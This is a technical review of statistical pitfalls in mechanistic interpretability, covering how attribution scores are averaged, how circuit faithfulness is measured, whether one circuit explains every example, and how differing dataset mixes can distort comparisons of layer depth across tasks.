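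The choice of roles affects the result. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose them. For the prompts about years, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When they also gave it a map of which tokens most affected GPT-2's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed version did. Small circuits built with the second set of roles were more faithful than those built with the first, which makes sense because the last two digits determine which answers are valid.

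All the examples must also have the same roles in the same order. In the name task, the recipient's name comes first in some prompts and second in others, so Haklay and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately. Putting both names into one role would have allowed a joint analysis but mixed the names' effects.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) groups tokens much more coarsely, with one set of features for each turn of a conversation. This keeps the diagrams small for long conversations. But averaging gives every token in a turn equal weight, even though the paper cites evidence that models concentrate information at certain tokens, such as full stops and the last token of a name.

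### Cancellation within one example

Effects can also cancel at a single position in a single example. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied this problem while looking for components that attribution patching misses. They already score each position separately and take absolute values before averaging over examples. To measure how much the examples would otherwise cancel, they use

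$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I_x\right|}{\sum_x |I_x|}$$

where $I_x$ is the measured effect of patching the component on example $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They report that cancellation between examples is frequent, but they did not test how much taking absolute values first improves the ranking.

Within one example, a component's indirect effect through later layers can largely cancel its direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. Taking the absolute value afterwards doesn't help, because the gradient has already combined the two effects.

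Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. With $L$ layers, they calculate $L$ versions of the score and combine their absolute values:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat I_{x,\ell}\right|$$

where $\hat I_{x,\ell}$ is the estimate for example $x$ with layer $\ell$ blocked. They divide by $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The combined score is $12.2/23 = 0.53$, which is still too low but five times the original estimate.

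The full method, AtP\*, also corrects the attribution scores of queries and keys. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in the key hardly affects that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. If patching lowers the attention score behind a weight of 0.999 by 10, the linear estimate of the new weight is 0.989, but the actual weight is 0.04. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

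GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, and its benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts, and only the query and key correction for attention components over many prompts. In either case, they suggest patching the highest-ranked components to remove false positives. To check for important components that ranked too low, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

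### What absolute values lose

Summing absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also keeps random errors from cancelling. Suppose an edge does nothing, but its score at each of 100 positions has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its signed sum will typically be within 1 of zero, while its absolute sum will be about 8. Ranking by absolute sum would put this edge above one with a real effect of 5 at one position and no error. The problem gets worse with longer inputs, because the absolute sum of the errors grows in proportion to the number of positions, while the typical size of their signed sum grows only with the square root of that number.

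Absolute values also combine helpful and harmful effects. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used a benchmark with two measures of circuit quality. One is how well the circuit performs the task, so the benchmark's standard method ranks edges by signed score and leaves out the harmful ones. The other is how closely the circuit matches the full model, including its mistakes, so the standard method ranks edges by absolute score. Nikankin and colleagues found that the absolute ranking could include too many harmful edges, which made the circuit match the full model less closely.

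One method reserves a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest with edges ranked by absolute score. On validation data for the GPT-2 name task, this reduced the mismatch with the full model from 0.041 to 0.022. It helped in only three of the six combinations of model and task, and the best share varied between them.

A second remedy is to keep only edges whose average score is reliably above or below a threshold, because some scores change sign when the data is resampled. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten resampled versions of the data, the sign varied for 9.1% of edges in the GPT-2 name task and 6.5% in a multiple-choice task with Qwen-2.5. Keeping only the reliable edges improved task performance in all six combinations but worsened the match with the full model in four.

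Their reliability test is more lenient than it looks because they divide the spread between resamples by $\sqrt{10}$, although that spread already measures the score's uncertainty. The resulting interval is about a third as wide as a normal 95% interval, and it would keep shrinking if they resampled the same data more times.

Researchers can select edges by absolute score and still report their signs. Marks and colleagues do this in their circuit diagrams, where helpful features are blue and harmful ones are red. The colours show the sign of the average effect, so a feature that helps on some examples and harms on others gets only one colour. Reporting $P$ and $Q$ for each feature would show both effects.

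## Deciding whether one circuit describes every example

After averaging each edge's score over a dataset, researchers usually rank the edges and add them from the top until the circuit reproduces a target share, often 80%, of the model's behaviour on held-out prompts. They then present the result as the model's circuit for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this procedure always returns a single circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently from others.

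### Averaging faithfulness over prompts

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues use a common version:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. It equals $m(G)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ when everything is ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated one. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit that scores 1.2 exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer, so it is a worse description of the model than one that scores 1.

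A researcher can average $m$ over the prompts and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average. Suppose the fully ablated model scores zero on both of these prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| Average | 5.25 | 4.25 | −0.05 |

The ratio of the averages is 4.25/5.25, or 0.81, while the average of the ratios is −0.05. If $d_x$ is the denominator for prompt $x$ and $f_x$ is the faithfulness on that prompt, the ratio of averages is

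$$\frac{\sum_x d_x f_x}{\sum_x d_x}$$

so each prompt counts in proportion to how strongly the full model prefers the right answer. Prompt 1 gets 95% of the weight, which hides the fact that the circuit prefers the wrong answer on prompt 2. The average of the ratios has the opposite weakness. If the full model's preference on prompt 2 were 0.01, that prompt's ratio would be −50 and would swamp everything else. Reporting the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer avoids both problems, though it ignores how strong the preference is.

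Whether we divide the averages or average the ratios matters for the best-known circuit, the one for the GPT-2 Small name task. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, a figure calculated as a ratio of averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that few individual prompts came close to 100% and that some exceeded 10,000%. Averaging the per-prompt ratios gave a substantially different result.

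A small denominator can also make the score for a whole dataset unreliable. In one of Rai and colleagues' datasets, the fully ablated model did almost as well as the full model, so two random resamples of the same test prompts could give faithfulness scores about 122 percentage points apart. The researchers left that comparison out for this reason.

### How the ablation affects the score

Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation test:

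- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

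The replacement value determines what the circuit has to do. Setting an activation to zero removes all its information, while replacing it with an average over similar prompts removes only the information that varies between them. Every prompt in the name task calls for a name, so an average over such prompts preserves the information that a name comes next. A circuit can therefore pass the test with averages by selecting the right name, but with zeros it must also compute that a name is needed.

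Miller and colleagues also retested part of a circuit that helps Pythia-2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. The original study had replaced the ablated values with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced them with values from another prompt, accuracy fell to zero, because those values push the model towards a different athlete's sport.

Ablating components is a looser test than ablating edges, because an intact component keeps all its outgoing connections, including those the circuit leaves out. The name-task circuit was a set of edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose from 87% to nearly 150%. They recommend testing a circuit at the level where it was defined, whether components or edges.

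*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* later measured the same gap on its copying task and found an error in the other direction. It tested the edges that recurred in every condition it studied. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only those edges, raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect in a component-level test.

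### Choosing the size of the circuit

A circuit can meet a target for average faithfulness and still lack a whole mechanism. Suppose a model handles 90% of prompts in one way and 10% in another. A circuit with only the first mechanism scores 1 on the first group and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.9 if every prompt has equal weight. A search that stops at 0.8 would end before adding any edges for the second mechanism. As with a head that matters on few inputs, the loss is hard to see in the average, even if the rare prompts are the dangerous ones.

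A different problem with fixing the number of edges is that a larger circuit isn't always better. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used seven methods to find circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the task of filling in a year later than one in the prompt. The circuits had between 10 and 33 edges. Six of them, including the smallest, gave a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, while the largest did so on 41%.

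Testing a circuit at several sizes shows whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff, but not whether the circuit combines several mechanisms, because adding edges can improve either kind of circuit.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether the usual procedure can merge mechanisms by giving it a mixture of two tasks. One was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in each of two boxes and the model has to name the contents of one. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs of a pair. Each search used 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

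| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits fail on each other's task, which suggests that the model solves the tasks differently. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, so its scores alone give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

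Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains just 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it is equally faithful on arithmetic. By this measure, more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges were not needed, which left room for edges used in entity binding.

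The result held for all ten pairs of tasks that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG across three models. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. The prompts don't have to be split evenly between the two tasks. In GPT-2 Small, only 30% of the prompts had to come from the name task for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of that task's own circuit.

However, merging does not always happen. Plain edge attribution patching showed it clearly in seven of nine task pairs, but the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 for arithmetic and 0.08 for entity binding, so it mostly served one task. In GPT-2 Small, ablating every edge directly also produced a merged circuit for the name task and a task of continuing repeated sequences, but this method is too slow for large models.

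### Variants of a single task

Even a dataset for one task could accidentally mix examples that need different circuits, as if it combined arithmetic with entity binding. To check for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the wording, such as active and passive sentences, and others changed the number of people or boxes. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the score would typically vary between resamples of the test prompts.

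Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for the last box scored 0.93 on those questions. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might only overlap.

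The count of failures is probably too high. The allowance for chance accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit, which can matter a great deal. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a circuit found on active sentences scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52. A variant's own circuit is therefore not a reliable guide to the best score possible on that variant.

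Under this criterion, higher scores also count as better above 1. In one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the borrowed circuit scored 0.96 and the variant's own circuit scored 1.08. The borrowed circuit counts as failing, although its score is closer to the full model's. The clearest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from pairs with large shortfalls in both directions, such as the first and last boxes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the borrowed circuits fell short by 18 and 39 points.

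### Grouping examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to sort the examples into groups before averaging, then find a circuit for each group. Their version works in four steps:

1. Score every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, record which edges hold 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per example and sort similar examples into groups with a standard clustering method.
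4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

In GPT-2 Small, the method divided a mixture of the name task and the sequence task into seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. The circuits for one task's groups scored near zero on almost all examples of the other task. When the researchers grouped the examples at random, each group's circuit explained both tasks about equally well.

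The evidence is weaker within single tasks. The method separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. But the groups' circuits clearly explained different examples in only four of those pairs, and circuits from random groups did so in two. In the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because choosing it automatically produced too many.

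A clustering method will divide almost any dataset, so finding groups doesn't prove that the model has several mechanisms. Examples could also have different scores because their wording differs, or because the gradient approximation is less accurate for some of them. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. A researcher could test one by patching an edge that only one group's circuit contains and checking whether this affects only that group's examples.

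### How much circuits vary between samples

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the model, researchers need to know how much circuits differ by chance. Méloux and colleagues tested this on three tasks and three models. They created 100 resampled versions of each dataset by drawing prompts with replacement, then searched for a circuit using each version. The average Jaccard similarity between two circuits' edges was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share about 72% of their edges.

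Rai and colleagues found a similar overlap, 0.58, between circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts. Among their other overlaps, the median was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer either way, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Only 0.45 is clearly low when compared with 0.58 rather than 1.

Much of the variation comes from the edge scores. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So an edge with a score near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit when a few prompts change.

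Circuits were more stable across new prompts than across resampled ones. Their similarity was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases, but 0.561 for resampling. This is odd, because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual edges, but that doesn't explain why resampling changes circuits more than new data does. The resampling result may therefore overstate how unstable circuits are in practice.

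How researchers combine the scores can matter more than the sample. Researchers built two circuits for the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the sum of the scores for one and the median for the other, with all other settings the same. The circuits' similarities to a common reference circuit were 0.57 and 0.09, respectively, but each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 20% of prompts.

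Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. They call this threshold tentative. They also distinguish instability from the deeper problem that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. More data would reduce instability but not this deeper problem.

### Different circuits for the same computation

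*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. It keeps the copying task the same but varies how common the words are, using four bands of training-data frequency and a control condition that mixes them. For each of these five conditions, the researchers found three circuits in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. They used ACDC, which removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output.

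In every model, circuits from different bands shared fewer edges than circuits from the same band. The difference in Jaccard similarity was small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four bigger models. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

The paper tested this by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one band. If the added edges did something special for that band, they should have helped it far more than the others. The test compares the two gains in accuracy:

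$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

The result was between 81% and 97%, so the supposedly specialised edges helped everywhere. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common edges lacked, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable. Only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three of its circuits. Most of these band-specific edges seem to be ones that ACDC happened to keep when others would also have worked.

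Moving the ACDC threshold to the next value up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. The choice of threshold therefore hardly affected the conclusion about what the circuit does.

To check that the test could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six, the circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and transfer efficiency was about −6%.

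Some uncertainty remains about the frequency bands because the added edges helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little to compare. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so it would miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

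These findings are compatible with Rai and colleagues' results, because changing a word's frequency doesn't change the required computation, whereas asking about the eighth box instead of the first may well change it. But the frequency study shows that one-way transfer can be misleading. In Pythia-1.4B, rare-word circuits scored 92% on common words, while common-word circuits scored 72% on rare ones. The paper attributes the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept more edges. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges, so their one-way results need another explanation.

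### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should recur from one example to the next, and it should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both properties in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. They found a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S_P$ then consisted of every unit that appeared in at least a share $P$ of the examples' circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

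$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG scores and $P$ at 50%, the results were:

| Units in the circuit | Median reuse | Extra damage from the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
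| Single neurons in feed-forward blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but include almost none of the neurons active on a given example. Preliminary tests with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

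Depending on $P$, the task's circuit can be one that no example has. If half the examples use one head and half use another, a threshold of exactly 50% puts both heads in the circuit, while any higher threshold leaves both out. Mean reuse for whole components fell to 60.8% when $P$ was 85% and to 38.5% when it was 100%, so examples can vary considerably even though reuse is high at 50%. Reuse also depends on the size cutoff, and keeping 30% of components per example instead of 10% raised the median to 98%.

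Li and Subramani found that component circuits are not specific to one task, whereas Rai and colleagues found that arithmetic and entity-binding circuits failed on each other's task. Both findings can hold because the studies ran opposite tests. Li and Subramani removed a circuit from the model, which would damage every task if the circuit contained parts that every task needs. Rai and colleagues kept only the circuit, which would fail on another task if it lacked even a few of the edges that task needs. Shared parts seem to be common. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 feed-forward blocks and one attention sink.

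The scoring method also strongly affects which components end up in the circuit. When Li and Subramani replaced EAP-IG with relevance patching, the contrast between components and neurons remained, but the circuits changed. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

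## Comparing layers across tasks and datasets

Many researchers try to identify which layers perform a task, rather than which individual components form a circuit. Their findings guide later decisions, such as where to edit a model. They usually train probes on each layer to see where a property becomes decodable, or disturb the early or late layers and measure how much performance drops. Both methods average over every example in a dataset, so two tasks can seem to use different layers only because their datasets contain different kinds of examples.

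### Average depth

Probing each layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. To compare tasks, researchers often reduce each curve to an average depth. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) does this in two ways.

For the first, they trained a series of probes, each of which could read one more layer than the last. If $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe that reads everything up to layer $\ell$, the gain from that layer is

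$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If layers 2, 3 and 4 add 10, 20 and 10 percentage points to the score and the other layers add nothing, the expected layer is 3. The paper treats this as only a pseudo-expectation, and a layer that lowers the score gets a negative weight.

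The second measure uses one probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers. The probe learns a weight $s^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$. The weights sum to one, and the average depth is $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$.

Tenney and colleagues found that BERT's layers handled language tasks in roughly the same order as traditional language software. Parts of speech came first, then grammatical structure, then tasks that depend more on meaning, such as working out which words refer to the same person. This order held for averages over a dataset, but often not for single sentences.

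### When the mix of examples decides the order

Suppose that a model resolves short phrases at layer 3 and long ones at layer 8, whatever the task. Short phrases make up 80% of task A's dataset and 20% of task B's. The average depth is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 8 = 4$ for task A and $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 8 = 7$ for task B. Task A seems to happen three layers earlier, but only because its dataset has more short phrases.

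The average can also reverse a real difference. The last row of this table changes the example so that task A needs one more layer than task B for both kinds of phrase:

| | Short phrases | Long phrases | Share of short phrases | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task B | 3 | 8 | 20% | 7 |
| Task A, same depths as B | 3 | 8 | 80% | 4 |
| Task A, one layer later than B | 4 | 9 | 80% | 5 |

Task A is now later than task B for every phrase, but its average is still two layers earlier.

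Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two famous cases. One treatment for kidney stones had the higher recovery rate overall but the lower rate both for small stones and for large ones. At the University of California, Berkeley, total graduate admissions figures suggested gender bias, while those for separate departments showed the opposite pattern. The first two rows of the table are an example of a weaker case, Yule's association paradox, in which the groups show no difference but the total does.

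The averages in the table correctly describe the two datasets, but they are misleading when a researcher treats them as facts about the tasks.

### Phrase length in BERT

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested whether context length could account for the order of tasks in BERT. They defined this as the distance between the first and last token a prediction concerns. Recognising a two-word name has a short context, while linking a pronoun to a name 30 words earlier has a long one. They reproduced the earlier findings, then calculated the expected layer separately for each range of context lengths.

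In every range, dependency parsing (finding which words depend on which grammatically) had a lower expected layer than named entity recognition. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared only long dependencies, of 9 tokens or more, with names in the 3–5 range, parsing had the higher expected layer. They chose this extreme mix to produce a full Simpson's reversal.

Varying the mix of lengths for each task can put seven tasks in 196 different orders. That is about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders, so at least some pairs of tasks must keep their order under any mix. Length can therefore change much of the pipeline, but it doesn't explain all of it.

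For a fairer comparison of tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the first one's mix of context lengths:

$$\sum_c P(c \mid t_1)\left[E(c, t_2) - E(c, t_1)\right]$$

Here $E(c,t)$ is the expected layer of task $t$ for context lengths in range $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of $t_1$'s examples in that range. In the example with equal depths, the result is zero for any mix of lengths. In BERT, this correction raised one difference from almost nothing to about 1.2 layers and cut another from roughly 0.85 layers to 0.12. For some pairs of tasks, the order depended on the mix, so the paper also recommends plotting the expected layer for each range of lengths.

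Giving both datasets the same share of short phrases and then calculating one expected layer for each would not be enough. If the score is plain accuracy, the expected layer of a whole dataset is

$$E = \frac{\sum_c p_c\, G_c\, E_c}{\sum_c p_c\, G_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of examples in group $c$, $E_c$ is their expected layer, and $G_c$ is the total accuracy they gain from all the layers. Groups that gain more therefore count more. Suppose both datasets are half short phrases, and task A gains 40 points on short phrases and 10 on long ones, while task B gains 10 and 40. With depths of 3 and 8, the expected layers are again 4 and 7. Slobodkin and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it calculates an expected layer for each group first and then weights the groups only by their number of examples.

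### Later probing studies

Later studies partly support the pipeline. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that language models analyse syntax before meaning, and partially confirms this order with its own geometric methods.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1, for a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). Linear probes identified the dictionary form with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy then declined, reaching 0.3 in one model. Their accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in nearly every case. Small nonlinear probes lost less accuracy on the dictionary form, so later layers still encoded some of that information nonlinearly.

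An expected layer would not show that one property fades while the other remains. Its probes always have access to the early layers, so both properties would appear to belong there.

Li and Subramani attribute the contrast between dictionary forms and inflections to how models encode the two properties. But part of the gap could come from the difficulty of the task, because a probe has to choose among thousands of dictionary forms and far fewer inflections. They also found that rare words were the hardest to identify, so a dataset with more rare words would give a lower curve for the same model. This complicates comparisons between languages. Accuracy on dictionary forms fell from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish but only to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Russian, and the two datasets may differ in how many rare words they contain.

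Even a well-matched comparison of probes shows only where information is available. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that probe results for syntax did not predict how well the models did on targeted grammar tests.

### Disturbing early and late layers

Disturbing a layer tests its effect on the output. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing this effect across datasets can wrongly suggest that some layers specialise in one kind of task. Suppose that disturbing a model's early layers harms its predictions on maths solutions much more than on encyclopedia articles, while disturbing its late layers harms both about equally. This doesn't necessarily mean that the early layers specialise in maths, because a dataset's accuracy is an average over all its target tokens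 (the tokens the model has to predict), and different datasets contain different kinds of targets.

They compared GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with solutions, with Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. They disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers by moving each layer's output a fifth of the way towards its average at the same token position. The damage to dataset $C$ from disturbing layers $B$ is the loss of accuracy:

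$$D_B(C) = \text{acc}_{\text{intact}}(C) - \text{acc}_{\text{disturbed } B}(C)$$

Their main measure, the contextual ablation interaction (CAI), is a difference of differences:

$$\text{CAI} = \left[D_E(R) - D_E(N)\right] - \left[D_L(R) - D_L(N)\right]$$

where $E$ and $L$ are the early and late layers, $R$ is GSM8K and $N$ is Wikitext. A positive value means that GSM8K suffers more than Wikitext by a wider margin when the early layers are the disturbed ones.

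Li and colleagues used an unusual scoring method, checking whether the model's top prediction for the next token matched the token three places ahead. The CAI was positive in all five models they tested this way. In Qwen2.5-7B it was +0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

They then calculated the CAI separately for five types of target token in three of the models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
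|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All types except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The result for all targets was positive only because of whitespace. In "The answer is 9", the tokenizer makes the space before the number a separate token, and such spaces are common in maths solutions. For Qwen, whitespace made up 8.1% of the targets in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext.

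### Why whitespace had such a large effect

Qwen's whitespace result of +0.518 is the sum of −0.101 from the early layers and +0.619 from the late layers. The late part is large because disturbing the late layers improved the score.

After that disturbance, Qwen's top prediction was a space at 70% of positions in GSM8K, compared with 9% before. It predicted spaces about as often when the target was not a space. But a space is the most common target in GSM8K, so accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to at least 79% in all three models. On Wikitext, the disturbed models most often predicted a comma or "and", and accuracy on whitespace changed by at most 16 points.

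The formula counts this improvement on GSM8K as negative damage and subtracts it, which makes the CAI positive. A default guess that happened to be right therefore looked like evidence that early layers matter more for maths.

The negative results for other types may have a similar cause. A model that keeps predicting commas on Wikitext will get more of the punctuation right, which pushes the punctuation CAI down. The −0.025 that remains when whitespace is excluded is therefore weak evidence that late layers specialise in maths.

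### Separating the mix from the effect

For target type $\tau$, let $\pi_C(\tau)$ be its share of the targets in dataset $C$, and let $\Delta_C(\tau)$ be the damage from disturbing the early layers minus the damage from disturbing the late ones. If we average accuracy over tokens, then

$$\text{CAI} = \sum_\tau \pi_R(\tau)\Delta_R(\tau) - \sum_\tau \pi_N(\tau)\Delta_N(\tau)$$

Subtracting and adding $\sum_\tau \pi_R(\tau)\Delta_N(\tau)$ splits this into two parts:

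$$\text{CAI} = \sum_\tau \pi_R(\tau)\left[\Delta_R(\tau) - \Delta_N(\tau)\right] + \sum_\tau \left[\pi_R(\tau) - \pi_N(\tau)\right]\Delta_N(\tau)$$

The first part is what the CAI would be if both datasets had GSM8K's mix of targets. The second part comes from the difference between the two datasets' mixes. For Qwen, the parts are +0.0207 and +0.0057. The remaining −0.0011 arises because Li and colleagues averaged accuracy within each text before averaging over texts.

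The second part is less than a quarter of Qwen's total and is negative in the other two models, so the difference between the mixes doesn't explain most of the positive result. The more important finding is that whitespace has a very large effect in the opposite direction from every other type, so its share of the targets can determine the sign of the average.

We can estimate the share at which Qwen's result changes sign. If both datasets have a share $w$ of whitespace, and the other types average −0.025, the CAI is about

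$$0.518w - 0.025(1-w)$$

which is zero when $w$ is about 4.6%. GSM8K is above this share and Wikitext is below it. Giving both datasets GSM8K's mix therefore makes the CAI +0.021, while giving both Wikitext's mix makes it −0.012. The combined mix of the two datasets, with 5.3% whitespace, gives +0.004. In Gemma, the sign would change at only about 1.8%, so the CAI stays positive even with Wikitext's mix.

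The pooled result has the same sign as the result for whitespace, so this isn't Simpson's paradox, as Li and colleagues point out. Individual types also show differences, which rules out Yule's paradox. Using a shared mix removes the second part of the formula, but the answer still depends on which mix the researcher chooses. The split by type is more informative because it shows that there is no broad effect on maths for the shared mix to preserve.

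### How far the whitespace result extends

The whitespace effect appeared in every quarter of the texts, and it did not depend on the phrase "The answer is" at the end of each solution. A deliberately bad classification, which counted every token starting with a space as whitespace, reduced the effect by a factor of more than eight, but whitespace still had the largest positive effect in all three models.

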